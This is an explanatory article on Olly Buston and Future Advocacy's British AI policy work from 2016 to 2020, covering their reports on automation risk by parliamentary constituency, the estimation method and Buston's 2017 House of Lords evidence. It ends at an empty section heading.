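# Olly Buston and Future Advocacy's early work on AI policy in Britain, 2016–2020

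## Olly Buston, Future Advocacy and the 2016 report "An Intelligent Future?"

Olly Buston is a British campaigner who founded and runs Future Advocacy, a small London think tank and consultancy. In October 2016 Future Advocacy published "An Intelligent Future?", a report on what governments should do about artificial intelligence (AI). A committee of MPs had finished its own inquiry into the subject about two weeks earlier. Future Advocacy later estimated the share of jobs at high risk of automation in each MP's constituency. Buston gave evidence to a House of Lords committee, and in 2019 the organisation released faked election videos of Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn.

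### From poverty campaigns to AI

Buston spent his earlier career in international campaigning. He was Senior Advocacy Officer for Oxfam International in Washington, DC, where he led its global education campaign, according to ITU's *Olly Buston*, a profile by the UN telecommunications agency. Board Agenda's *Olly Buston*, a 2016 author profile in a British magazine for company directors, calls him "a key architect" of Make Poverty History, the 2005 coalition that pressed rich countries on aid, debt and trade. He was also Europe director of ONE, an anti-poverty organisation, for seven years, and a director of Walk Free, which campaigns against modern slavery. The ITU profile also lists a period as an Executive Director of the Labour Party. Profiles like these usually come from their subject, so "key architect" is probably Buston's own estimate of his part, but the two profiles agree on his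 main posts.

Future Advocacy's founding is harder to date. A business directory, femtech.health's *Future Advocacy AI Hubs*, gives 2003, which would place it before Make Poverty History and is probably a mistake. The organisation was active by 2016, when it sent evidence to the House of Commons. Its purpose was broad from early on. The ITU profile describes work on "some of the greatest challenges faced by humanity in the 21st Century", and the directory lists AI alongside education, HIV and nutrition. The directory also gives a staff of ten at most.

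Future Advocacy was a consultancy that helped clients change government policy and business practice. A later National Farmers' Union profile, *Olly Buston, Chief Executive, Future Advocacy*, calls it an advocacy, campaigning and communications agency. By then Buston had also spent seven years leading policy and government relations for the chef Jamie Oliver, working on food standards in trade deals and junk food advertising to children. The mention of clients suggests that Future Advocacy earned fees. None of these profiles names a backer for the AI work, so it is unclear whether anyone with a stake in the subject paid for it.

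### The Commons inquiry of 2016

In 2016 "AI" mostly meant machine learning, in which programs derive statistical rules from large amounts of example data, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Machine learning programs filtered spam and recognised speech. That March, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, though it could do nothing else.

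That same month the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines government science policy, opened an inquiry into robotics and AI. It did so after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and published its findings in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016.

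The committee had heard conflicting predictions about employment. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, had estimated that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years, and the Bank of England had estimated that up to 15 million were at risk. Angus Knowles-Cutler of the consultancy Deloitte cautioned that the Oxford figure considered only technology, and not political resistance, the difficulty of putting machines to work, or whether a machine would be cheaper than a person. Deloitte and DeepMind both expected new kinds of work to appear. The committee concluded that there was no consensus and did not endorse either view.

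Witnesses did agree about training, and the MPs bluntly criticised the government's record on it. The government's Digital Strategy, due in January 2016, had still not appeared. The government had no strategy for developing the skills that growth in robotics and AI would need, and there was no sign of the robotics leadership council that ministers had promised in March 2015. The UK Commission for Employment and Skills had studied the future of work in 2014, but the government gave the committee no indication that it had engaged with the findings. In July 2016 the government announced that the Commission would close.

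The committee's main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. It would set principles for developing and using AI, advise on any regulation needed and encourage public debate. Its members would include scientists, lawyers, philosophers and people from industry, campaigning organisations and the public. In the committee's press statement, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, the interim chair, Tania Mathias, said it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but wanted close scrutiny of the ethical and legal issues to begin at once.

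Future Advocacy sent written evidence, but nobody from it appeared as a witness. The committee quoted its submission twice, first for its warning that driverless cars could "bring redundancy to an entire industry of professional drivers". This was a strong claim, but not an unusual one for its time. A few paragraphs later, the committee cited Deloitte's estimate that 1,524,000 jobs in transport and storage, 74% of that workforce, had a high chance of being automated within two decades.

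In the second quotation, Future Advocacy wanted education to concentrate on abilities that machines would be "less good at for longer", among them getting on with other people, exercising judgement and coming up with ideas. Rose Luckin of University College London had similarly complained that schools concentrated on the routine cognitive skills that are easiest to automate. Osborne was less sure that any skills would stay safe from automation. He told the MPs that it was getting harder to name work that only people could do, because algorithms were starting to take over tasks from junior lawyers and accountants. The committee concluded that creativity might not protect anyone for long. Ten years on, with software that writes, draws and composes on request, Osborne's doubt looks better founded than the advice to schools, although Future Advocacy said only that machines would be less good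 at these things "for longer", not permanently.

The MPs used Future Advocacy's evidence to illustrate points that several witnesses had made. DeepMind, Deloitte and the trade body techUK, among others, had also stressed skills, and the MPs had already criticised the government over digital training in an earlier report, so the committee's conclusions probably can't be credited to Future Advocacy.

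### What "An Intelligent Future?" asked for

Future Advocacy's own report soon followed. The file's web address is timestamped 25 October 2016, thirteen days after the committee published. The magazine and ITU profiles both name Buston as the report's author, though he called it "our report".

The report's outline survives in *An intelligent future?*, a summary on the website of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons. According to the summary, AI would raise productivity, improve public services and make scientific breakthroughs possible, but it would also bring three risks: severe disruption to employment, a loss of privacy and accountability as machines analysed personal data more closely, and the replacement of humans in military decisions.

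Buston set out the first two in an article for Board Agenda on 13 December 2016. He wrote that AI "may well have a more profound impact than the industrial revolution", and in less time. He described the disagreement among economists over mass unemployment without taking a side. Pessimists thought that machines would take over routine intellectual work as they had physical work, leaving people little to do. Optimists replied that technology had always created jobs that nobody had imagined, and Buston gave "social media jobs" as a recent example. He also repeated, without giving a source, an estimate that 65% of children then in primary school would do jobs that did not yet exist.

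He was much less cautious about particular occupations. He considered the displacement of many professional drivers a matter of "when" and not "if". He thought most call-centre jobs would probably vanish once automated systems became good enough, and he estimated that around one million people in the UK held such jobs, in places that had already lost their industry. Jobs lost and gained can balance nationally while particular towns are ruined, and Future Advocacy took up that point in its constituency figures of 2017.

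Drawing on the report, Buston asked the government to commission detailed research into which jobs were most at risk, broken down by sector, geography, age group and gender. He then wanted the government to prepare a "smart strategy" for the job losses, covering retraining, job creation, financial support and psychological support. The research request is the stronger of the two, since a minister could have acted on it within weeks and anyone could have checked whether it had happened. In his article, Buston listed the strategy's parts without estimating its cost, naming a responsible department or setting priorities, though retraining a 55-year-old driver is very different from paying that driver an income. He recommended that schools teach creativity, lateral thinking, interpersonal skills, caring and adaptability, together with science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Adults would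 need to keep learning, largely under their own direction.

Ministers were slow to take up the research. In December 2017 an MP asked whether the business secretary would commission a formal assessment of automation's effect on regional economies over ten years. Claire Perry replied by citing the government's Industrial Strategy and a review of the AI industry by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti (Parallel Parliament, *Automation*, 2017). *AI Skills for Life and Work*, which researchers prepared for the government between November 2023 and March 2025, is closer to what Buston wanted. It combines patent and vacancy data with an existing model of the economy to estimate how AI may change the demand for labour up to 2035.

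### Personal data and accountability

Buston's second worry in Board Agenda was opacity, which he saw as two problems. People often do not know that an automated system is making a decision about them. Even when they do, the computer scientists who wrote the program may be unable to explain how it reached its answer, and outsiders cannot test the result if the data are private.

His example was software that American courts use to estimate whether a person will reoffend. It had wrongly flagged black people about twice as often as white people, and intellectual property law protected the algorithm from inspection. The case supports Buston's point about secrecy better than the one about unexplainable programs, because disclosure would have helped in this case, whereas publishing the code of a complicated learning system may not make it any easier to understand.

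He expected that businesses would have to explain such decisions in terms people could understand, and cited a "right to explanation" in new European rules, the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016. Lawyers have since disputed whether its text creates a right that strong.

Writing about privacy, Buston remarked, "What a strange contract it is when the customer signing doesn't read it", and noted that both the company and the customer know this. He raised consent again before the Lords a year later. He proposed a "New Deal On Data" between citizens, business and governments, under which people would know who collected what and why, but he gave it no legal form. He appealed partly to company directors' self-interest, arguing that without trust the public might turn against AI and refuse to use it. This is a sensible argument to make to directors, but a company that loses nothing by keeping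 its customers ignorant has no commercial reason to sign, and only law would make it comply.

### Autonomous weapons and the poll

The report had a section on military AI, a subject missing from the Board Agenda article. It also included a survey in which 50% of the people polled in the UK supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human command. Stop Killer Robots' summary gives the percentage but not the sample size, the question wording or how many of the other half were opposed rather than undecided, so it is unclear how far support exceeded opposition. Jordan (2013), in *'Killer robots' expected by 2033*, reported a YouGov poll in which 44% of British respondents wanted the country to sign an international agreement banning such weapons, 27% were against and 30% did not know, a 17-point lead for a ban without majority support.

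In January 2019 Amnesty International, a member of the campaign for a ban, published a poll in which 54% of UK respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons, somewhat more than in earlier polling. The figures of 44%, 50% and 54% are weak evidence of a rising trend, because YouGov asked about a treaty and Amnesty about the weapons themselves, and a difference of a few points could easily come from the wording. It is safer to conclude that a ban already had substantial support in Britain before Future Advocacy took up the issue.

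It is less clear whether Future Advocacy itself wanted a ban. The summary says that replacing humans in military decision-making "raises profound questions", which falls well short of calling for one. The poll was useful to people who did call for a ban, and Stop Killer Robots put the report on its website. A parliamentary committee on AI in weapon systems later took a more permissive line. In December 2023, in a statement carried by Wired-Gov, it welcomed a role for "responsible AI" in defence and urged the government to proceed cautiously, with ethical and legal principles at every stage and public backing.

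### The place of catastrophic risk

Neither the summary of "An Intelligent Future?" nor Buston's article mentions superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or the possibility that AI might escape human control. The subject was being discussed in Westminster that year. The Science and Technology Committee had heard from Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, and had received a joint submission from that institute and three other organisations with similar concerns. The committee's report repeated a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever".

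Buston did expect major change, and he told directors to expect an exponential curve where most people draw a straight line. He described social and economic consequences that a minister or a company board could start work on in 2016. MPs' researchers found the report useful in that form. *Artificial intelligence and automation in the UK* (Points and Potton, 2017), a House of Commons Library briefing published that December, cited it repeatedly, alongside the Royal Society's work on machine learning and the committee's report.

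## Which constituencies would automation hit hardest? The 2017 and 2020 reports

In 2016 Buston had asked ministers to find out which jobs were most at risk and where. Future Advocacy took up the second question itself. "The Impact of AI in UK Constituencies", published in October 2017, gave a figure for the jobs at risk in each parliamentary seat in England, Scotland and Wales. Pick, Chowdhury and Buston (2020) repeated the exercise with newer employment data in *Automation and Britain's New Political Landscape*, published two months after a general election in which many seats changed party.

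### How the estimates work

The calculation needs two sets of numbers. The Business Register and Employment Survey, an official survey of firms, gives the number of employees in each sector of each constituency. The accountancy firm PwC had estimated what share of the jobs in each sector, across the whole UK, was at high risk of automation by the early 2030s. Future Advocacy multiplied the two, added up the results for all the sectors in a seat and divided by the seat's total jobs:

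share at high risk = (E₁ × r₁ + E₂ × r₂ + …) ÷ (E₁ + E₂ + …)

Here E is the number of employees in a sector of the constituency and r is PwC's national rate for that sector.

The rates come from PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), by Richard Berriman and John Hawksworth, who built on two earlier studies. Frey and Osborne, the source of the 35% estimate that MPs had heard in 2016, asked machine learning experts to label a sample of occupations as automatable or not, then trained an algorithm on those labels to estimate every occupation's probability of automation. The economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that machines take over tasks, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. Using an OECD survey of individual workers, they cut the UK figure to 10%. Berriman and Hawksworth reran that study, concluded that its model wrongly pushed most jobs towards the middle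 of the probability scale, and built their own, which included workers' tasks, education and training. Their estimate was 30%. Like the other two, it relies on the labels given by Frey and Osborne's experts.

A job counted as "high risk" if its estimated probability of automation was 70% or more. Like the Oxford figure, this measured only what would be technically possible, as Berriman and Hawksworth stressed.

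Heywood and Middleton, near Manchester, had the highest share in the 2020 paper. Its three most automatable large sectors work out as follows:

| Sector | Jobs in the seat | PwC's national rate | Jobs at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 6,000 | 56.4% | 3,384 |
| Manufacturing | 5,000 | 46.4% | 2,320 |
| Retail | 3,500 | 44.0% | 1,540 |
| Together | 14,500 | 50.0% | 7,244 |

Another 4,500 people worked in business administration and support, which PwC rated at 37.4%. Including them lowers the share to 47%. The seat's overall figure was 39% because the rest of its jobs were in safer sectors, such as health and social work, which PwC rated at 17%, and education, at 8.5%.

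### The results of October 2017

McCall (2017), in *These Are The Areas That Are Most At Risk From Job Automation*, reported that Hayes and Harlington in west London had the highest share of jobs at risk, at 39.3%. It was followed by Crawley (37.8%), North Warwickshire (37.1%), Alyn and Deeside (36.8%), and Brentford and Isleworth (36.8%). Edinburgh South had the lowest share, at 21.8%, and Glasgow North, Liverpool West Derby, Oxford East and Wirral West were also below 23%.

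Future Advocacy's headline was that the old industrial areas of the Midlands and the north of England would suffer most, but its own list only partly fits that pattern. Three of the top five seats are in or near London and rank so high largely because of Heathrow and Gatwick airports, while two of the five safest are on Merseyside. The survey also counts jobs by where people work, not where they live. The Week's *Robots to replace one in five workers by 2030* put the number of workers in Hayes and Harlington at 92,150, and many airport staff must live in other constituencies. The map therefore could not show an MP how many constituents might need help.

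The press made its own mistakes. The Week wrote of the UK's 650 constituencies, but the correct number was 632 because the survey does not cover Northern Ireland's 18 seats. The Week and other outlets also gave "one in five" as the national figure, when it was roughly the result for the safest seat. PwC's national estimate was three in ten.

Future Advocacy also commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,108 adults, carried out between 29 September and 2 October 2017. According to Workplace Insight's *One-fifth of UK jobs under threat from automation* (2017), 2% were very worried that a machine might replace them in their own job and 5% were fairly worried. Asked separately about jobs in their local area, 28% were worried. Future Advocacy took the low figures as a sign of complacency. That is partly fair, but the 7% who were worried about their own job is a share of all adults, presumably including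 retired people with no job to lose. A survey of workers the following year, which MPs on the Commons business committee later cited, found 23% concerned that their current job might be automated.

Based on the map, Future Advocacy again asked for retraining, support for people who lost work and changes to education, but now wanted the help aimed at particular places and industries. Tech Monitor reported that Future Advocacy supported a "robot tax", but the passage it quoted supports only "a taxation model that results in fairer distribution" of the wealth from AI. The list of recommendations published by AI for Good, a UN programme, calls for research into alternative income and tax models, possibly including trials of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. PwC doubted both ideas. It thought a basic income might be unaffordable or too low to live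 on, and saw no reason to tax robots when other labour-saving machines were not taxed.

In Left Foot Forward's *Here's how automation will take up to 40 per cent*, Buston complained that no party had "a remotely adequate strategy" for AI while politicians at Westminster were looking at Brexit. He warned that automation could "greatly amplify geographic inequalities" and promised "great reward for whichever party gets this right". The choice of constituencies, rather than the travel-to-work areas or council districts that economists usually study, makes sense given this appeal to the parties, because MPs answer to their constituencies.

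### The "red wall" update of 2020

In December 2019 the Conservatives won a string of long-held Labour seats in the north, the Midlands and north Wales, which journalists called the "red wall". Boris Johnson had promised to "level up" the regions. Pick and colleagues estimated that 32% of jobs in 24 of these seats were at high risk of automation, against 27% nationally. They put the total across Britain at eight million jobs, with the largest numbers in retail, manufacturing and transport. The share was nearly 30% in small and medium towns and 27.2% in the core cities.

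The gap between 32% of jobs at risk in the red wall and 27% nationally may be too wide. The paper gives 66,000 health jobs at risk as 17% of 3.9 million, but 17% would be about 663,000. This may be only a typing error. If the smaller number went into the national total, however, that total would be about 600,000 jobs, or two percentage points, too low. That would help to explain why the national figure is lower than the figure for every type of settlement, from core cities to villages, and why PwC's rates produced 27% here and 30% in PwC's own report. The settlement figures may also be simple averages of seats, in which a small constituency counts as much as central London. Either way, the red wall's excess over the rest of the country could be nearer three points than five. LabourList's *32% of jobs in 'red wall' seats at risk of automation* (2020) gave the national figure as 30%, which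 matches PwC's report and not the paper.

The proposals were more concrete than those of 2016. Pick and colleagues suggested:

- training centres for renewable energy work in the affected areas, and continuing training for employees in skills such as critical thinking and care;
- moving the business department from London to the north;
- research into local tax relief for firms that create jobs, and tax and income reforms to spread the gains from automation;
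- better transport and broadband in the places most affected.

The proposal for training centres is the best of these because it specifies both a kind of work and a place to teach it. Moving a ministry would bring civil servants closer to the problem, but it would do little for a warehouse worker in Heywood. None of the proposals included a cost estimate.

### What a single national rate hides

Because every seat gets the same rate for each sector, two constituencies can differ only in their sectoral mix, meaning the shares of their jobs in retail, transport, health and so on. A factory making aircraft parts counts the same as one packing biscuits. Pick and colleagues conceded that sectoral mix might not be the most important factor in some places, and gave PwC's comparison of countries as an illustration. Japan and Germany both have more manufacturing than the UK, yet PwC put Japan at 21%,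 the UK at 30% and Germany at 35%. (The 2020 paper gives Germany 38%, which is PwC's figure for the United States.)

PwC's breakdown of these differences amounts to a test of Future Advocacy's method. Japan's mix of industries alone would have raised the British figure by four points, to 34%, but the way Japanese people work within each sector lowered it by 13 points. Sales staff in Japan, for instance, spend more time on planning and organising and less on manual tasks. Multiplying Japanese employment by British rates would therefore have given 34%, compared with PwC's 21%. For the United States, the same calculation would have given 30%, compared with PwC's 38%.

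British constituencies differ less from one another than Britain does from Japan, so the errors should be smaller, but they still exist. *The Automation Impact*, Fyans's 2018 report for the think tank Localis, compared Coventry and Leicester, two Midlands cities. Manufacturing provided 12% of employment in Coventry and 13% in Leicester, but about one in five of Coventry's manufacturing jobs was low-skilled, against one in two of Leicester's. Applying a national rate means counting the two workforces as equally replaceable. Similarly, PwC explained its fairly low British rate for finance by the weight of highly educated City of London professionals, but the same rate applies to a back office processing insurance claims in a northern town.

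These errors probably made the map understate the differences between constituencies. Education was the strongest predictor in PwC's model, with 46% of jobs at high risk among people with GCSEs or less and 12% among graduates. According to the 2020 paper's own figures, 13% of people in West Bromwich West had a degree, compared with 52% in Kensington. A model that used this information would have produced a larger gap in risk between the two constituencies.

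Pick and colleagues did not estimate job creation, which would also have widened the gap. They cited evidence that new kinds of work cluster in cities and accounted for 9.8% of jobs in central London by 2014. The survey also leaves out farms and self-employed people below the thresholds for VAT and payroll tax, which probably excludes many taxi drivers and builders.

The estimates of how many jobs were at risk are less reliable than the ranking of constituencies. The House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Automation and the future of work* (2019) cited an Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimate that only 7.4% of workers were at high risk. The ONS's map of England still showed low risk in most of London and the South East and high risk in poor former industrial areas. A different model therefore supported Future Advocacy's geography, although the two estimates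 of the number of jobs at risk differed by a factor of four. The MPs also concluded, as Future Advocacy had not, that Britain's problem was too few robots. PwC thought it reasonable, in its *UK Economic Outlook* (2018), to scale its own estimates down "by a factor of two thirds" for economic, legal and organisational barriers. The 2020 paper kept the unadjusted rates of 2017, but it would have served readers better to include the adjusted rates as well.

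### Which jobs and places are exposed now

The AI that spread through British workplaces after 2022 writes, codes and summarises, but does not drive lorries or stack shelves. As a result, the pattern of which constituencies are most exposed to automation has almost reversed.

Focaldata's *The "collar flip".... what if class politics shifted in the UK?* (2025) combined a score for each occupation's exposure to AI with census data for constituencies in England and Wales. The five most exposed were all in London: Richmond Park, Hampstead and Highgate, Cities of London and Westminster, Battersea, and Wimbledon. Great Grimsby and Stoke Central, both on Future Advocacy's red wall list, were among the ten least exposed. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation politics and the future of work* reported that high-risk areas in the older models had been more likely to vote to leave the European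 Union. Focaldata's exposed areas instead look like a map of the Remain vote. Focaldata is a polling company, and the author of this blog post called it a "cursory look", but more careful work points the same way.

*London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (Dwan-O'Reilly, 2026), a paper for the Greater London Authority, used the International Labour Organization's scores for how many of an occupation's tasks generative AI could perform. London had the highest exposure, with at least 46% of workers in exposed jobs against 38% across the UK, followed by the South East and the East of England. Like Future Advocacy, Dwan-O'Reilly counted jobs at the workplace, so commuting does not explain the reversal. In both information technology and finance, 77% of London's workers were exposed. Skilled trades, care work and cleaning scored low. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025),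 a study that used language models to rate tasks in British jobs, ranked elementary storage, process plant and construction occupations lowest. These are close to the kinds of work in which PwC had found some of the highest risks.

Clerical work is the most exposed in the London figures, with 61% of administrative staff in the highest band. The sector method could hardly have detected this, because it counts a hospital secretary as a health worker, and health was one of PwC's safest sectors. Yet health and education together employ almost 43,000 Londoners in the most exposed jobs.

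Exposure to AI does not necessarily lead to job loss, and the evidence on what employers are doing is mixed. Bank Underground's *Canaries in the column?* (2026), an article on the Bank of England's staff blog, reported a correlation of −0.70 across 26 occupations between exposure to AI and growth in advertised vacancies, a strong sign that hiring has weakened most in exposed work. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) also found that UK job postings grew faster in less exposed occupations. But British Progress's *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* (2026) found that employment had risen by 5% to 10% in exposed occupations and fallen by 2% to 4% in the least exposed, such as bricklaying and refuse collection. These findings are compatible, since a firm can stop recruiting juniors long before it dismisses anyone, and builders lose work for reasons unrelated to AI. Dwan-O'Reilly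 also found it hard to separate the effect of AI from a generally weaker labour market. If AI reduces hiring first, young people in London have more to fear than people expected in 2017. Jaffer's *Young Londoners 'highly exposed' to risk of AI taking jobs* (2026) reported that members of the London Assembly heard that warning in November 2026.

This does not prove the 2017 estimates wrong, because they concerned the early 2030s and covered robots and driverless vehicles as well as software. Dwan-O'Reilly still expects automation to reach transport, though in Britain it remains largely confined to trials. But the changes have not come in the expected order. If a government had put all its retraining money into Heywood and Crawley in 2020, it would have prepared for a change that had barely begun by 2026 and missed the one that came first.

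### Who used the figures

The clearest use of the figures was in Wales. In April 2018 Future Advocacy presented Welsh results at an event with PwC, the employers' body CBI Wales, Universities Wales and Sophie Howe, the Future Generations Commissioner, whose job is to make public bodies think about the long term. *The Impact of AI in Welsh Constituencies* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2018) put the share of jobs at high risk between 26% and over 36%, with Alyn and Deeside highest. Matthew Fenech of Future Advocacy said change was already under way, and pointed to the retailer Shop Direct, which planned to replace three warehouses in Greater Manchester with one automated site in the East Midlands. CBI Wales promised to write to every Welsh Assembly member and MP with the figures for their seat. The Welsh Government had already announced a review of digital innovation, so the figures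 did not prompt it. Howe accepted the need to plan but preferred to ask how automation could improve public services.

Local newspapers and websites could use the figures without help. *Watch out Deeside the robots are coming* (Deeside.com, 2017) said that robots and computers would be doing up to 37% of local jobs by 2030, presenting a technical risk as a forecast.

North Warwickshire's council put a rival report, from Localis, on its website. It had some reason to, since Fyans ranked the district first in the country for total exposure, at 38.6%. Fyans used PwC's rates and the same business survey as Future Advocacy, but didn't mention Future Advocacy. Two think tanks used the same public data within a year, which suggests that the idea was fairly obvious and that Future Advocacy's contribution was to do it early and attach an MP's name to each number.

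Central government still has no current map of its own. In October 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the technology department had made no recent assessment of AI exposure by region, and referred to a 2023 education department study (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Others have continued to map exposure by constituency. In June 2026 a lecturer from King's College London showed parliamentarians a new constituency map of AI exposure at a briefing (CPA UK, *AI and the Future of Work*, 2026).

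## Buston's evidence to the House of Lords committee, November 2017

A month after publishing the constituency map, Buston took its findings to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Lords had set up the committee in June 2017 to consider the technology's economic, ethical and social implications. It had thirteen members and was chaired by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones. The House of Lords' *Call for evidence* (2017) invited anyone to submit up to six sides of A4 by 6 September.

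Buston appeared on 14 November, at the eleventh session, alongside Henrietta Moore and Richard Susskind. Moore directed the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London. Susskind had written a doctorate on AI and law in the 1980s and, with his son Daniel, a book on the future of the professions. The transcript, published by UK Parliament, covers questions 95 to 104 and is mostly about work. Buston had to answer objections on the spot, unlike in his articles and reports.

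### Who would bear the disruption

Buston began with research showing that repetitive tasks in predictable surroundings were the easiest to automate. He cited a McKinsey estimate that in 60% of occupations, existing technology could do more than 30% of the tasks, and he expected heavy investment by companies and armed forces to speed up automation. He said researchers largely agreed that many jobs would go and that the disruption would be severe, but disagreed on whether enough new jobs would replace the old ones.

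Buston argued that even if the country ended up richer, the losses would fall on particular groups and places. Many of the most exposed constituencies were in the north and the Midlands, which had already been through one industrial decline. He praised the government's recent review of the AI industry for its thinking about opportunities, but said that neither the government nor any party had done enough for the people and regions that stood to lose.

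Viscount Ridley, a Conservative peer and science writer, objected that people had been issuing "bloodcurdling warnings" about automation since the threshing machine. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had predicted that computers in factories would bring an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty", and in 1964 a commission had told President Johnson much the same. Employment had grown throughout, and Ridley asked why it should be different this time.

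Susskind answered that new jobs would appear, but that machines would eventually do those as well. Buston disputed that earlier rounds of automation had been so harmless. He suggested that fascism, communism and the Second World War resulted partly from inequalities that the Industrial Revolution had created. Ridley asked what had been fair about the 18th century. Buston replied that he was no historian of the period, but that there had perhaps been an equilibrium, however unfair, which industry then upset. He added that this "may be quite a weak answer".

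Fascism and the war had too many other causes to prove anything about automation. Buston had better evidence available for his point, which was about who loses jobs rather than the total number of jobs that Ridley was discussing. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, two economists whom the committee later cited, had found large falls in employment and wages in the American areas most exposed to industrial robots, though David Autor had drawn more optimistic conclusions from the history of automation. Later in the session, the Bishop of Oxford gave a British example when he described the Yorkshire communities still recovering from the loss of mines and steelworks.

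Buston also suggested that Brexit and Donald Trump's election were partly reactions against automation. This is more plausible, since areas at high risk from automation tended to vote Leave, but that correlation does not show that automation caused the vote.

Buston described a "profoundly optimistic" future in which machines did more of the work and people flourished, but he thought the "path of least resistance" led to greater inequality, greater unemployment and damaged communities. He thought reaching the better outcome would take a huge political effort. The history Ridley cited weakens Buston's warning about unemployment, but not his warning about inequality. Buston's only reason for expecting a break with the past was that machines would now do the work themselves instead of helping people do it. This is a short version of Susskind's argument, and Buston offered no further evidence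 for it.

### Are job forecasts worth making?

Lord Levene asked how robust the predictions of job losses were. Susskind found many of them "entirely unreliable" because they were based on the tasks that make up a job today. New technology often leads people to reorganise the work completely, so a job can disappear even if no machine can copy it. Patients want health rather than surgeons as such, he said, and in 50 years non-invasive treatment might have replaced the operation, with no need for a robot surgeon. Moore called the predictions "evidence light" but thought governments had to work with what they had, and she praised Buston's attention to specific places.

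Buston agreed that everyone was uncertain, but thought it important to ask what would happen to existing jobs, because an exciting conversation about a new society might not seem very relevant to a 55-year-old long-distance driver in Texas. He conceded that his local figures were less certain than national ones, since a constituency might contain only about 50,000 jobs. Hayes and Harlington, the seat of Labour's John McDonnell, had ranked highest, but Buston said it was "meaningless to stop there". He said the next step was to ask why, and to bring politicians together with the local employers who decide whether to hire, fire or install AI.

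That is a good defence against a charge of false precision, but it only partly answers Susskind. The map's use of one national rate for each sector was a greater weakness than its small sample sizes, and modesty about sample sizes does not correct it. A finer map would still be based on counts of tasks. Talking to employers is more promising, because a firm knows that it plans to close a warehouse well before any model of tasks could detect the closure.

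Susskind was also less sceptical about his own forecasts. He expected workers to be redeployed in the 2020s and to have far less work in the 2030s and 2040s, and he gave no figures for either forecast. But when Lord St John asked about white-collar jobs, Susskind correctly said that AI would affect them as pervasively as blue-collar ones, which the constituency map missed. In Britain, generative AI has since reached office work first.

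### Taxing work when machines do it

The Bishop of Oxford found the prospect of uneven change "chilling and disturbing" and asked what to do about it now. Buston answered with an argument about tax. He said that capital had provided the infrastructure while labour did the work, but that machines and software, which are capital, would in future do the work too. A state that relies on taxing wages would then lose revenue just as more people needed its help. He also said that income tax discouraged firms from hiring, though employers' National Insurance would have been a better example because firms pay it directly on their wage bill. He called income tax the second-biggest source of revenue, but it is the biggest.

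Buston did not propose a particular tax. He thought Bill Gates had been slightly flippant in suggesting a tax on robots, and had meant to start a conversation. Buston said it would be "a bit silly" to count robots when most automation is software. He welcomed trials of universal basic income, including one planned in Fife, and said the idea had potential. But he cautioned that people get much of their sense of purpose from work, and that a payment does not replace that purpose.

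Susskind thought a basic income and "a little bit of tax on a robot" would not begin to deal with the problem, because most of the value would go to the few who owned the data, software and hardware. Moore asked who would own the robots, and suggested that a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, might pay a dividend to everyone else. Her proposal follows more directly from Buston's premise that income is moving from workers to owners than his own proposals do. A government can respond to such a shift by taxing the owners or by giving more people a share of what they own, and Buston discussed only taxing them.

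### What Buston asked the government to do

Buston called himself "an absolute optimist" about AI in public services and the economy, and he wanted the government to invest heavily in it through its industrial strategy. He said universities and technology companies would also need to keep attracting foreign talent after Brexit. He had just told the peers that poor data and low wages might be slowing the adoption of AI. Public investment would therefore speed up the displacement that worried him, and he did not say how to make sure workers got help before they were displaced.

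Lord Giddens asked whether it was too early to plan for the effect on jobs. Buston replied, in effect, that it definitely was not. He repeated Future Advocacy's requests for research on where jobs would be lost and for targeted support for the affected regions. Call centres were again his main example, and he sensibly gave no date for job losses there. Contact Centre Systems, a company in the industry, told the committee in writing that the number of people needed to deal with customers would fall by around 40% by 2020, but no fall on that scale had happened by then.

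Buston wanted the government to publish a White Paper on education, setting out its plans before legislating. It would largely repeat his 2016 recommendations but put them in order of priority, with technical subjects first, especially for girls, and creativity and interpersonal skills in the longer term. He argued for starting early because it is "very hard to teach a 44 year-old to be creative". He gave no evidence for this, and if it is true, it weakens the case for the adult retraining he also recommended.

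His proposals on data were more specific than in 2016. He said that people who accepted terms they had not read were in effect giving a company their own and their friends' data "for eternity". Buston wanted consent to cover a specific period and a specific function. He recognised that this could become "horrifically time-consuming" and hoped that software assistants would manage the permissions. The committee later described two projects of this type: Solid, led by the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, and the Hub of All Things, in which British universities were developing personal databases that each user controlled. Lord St John had also asked whether companies should pay people for their data, but Buston did not answer that question. Susskind doubted that the payments would be worth the cost of calculating them.

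Much of what Buston wanted took effect in May 2018 with the General Data Protection Regulation. It requires organisations to collect personal data only for stated purposes and to keep it no longer than necessary, but it has not ended the box-ticking.

Finally, Lord Holmes asked each witness for one recommendation. Susskind proposed a Minister for Artificial Intelligence in the Cabinet Office to work across departments, and Moore wanted attention to how the country distributed the new wealth. Buston supported both and added the education White Paper. He noted that MPs had mentioned AI only 19 times in the Commons the previous year, though even that was a record.

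No peer or witness at the session raised the possibility of people losing control of AI or of AI causing human extinction. The questions were about work, education and data, so the transcript doesn't show what Buston thought about either danger.

### The written evidence and the report on health

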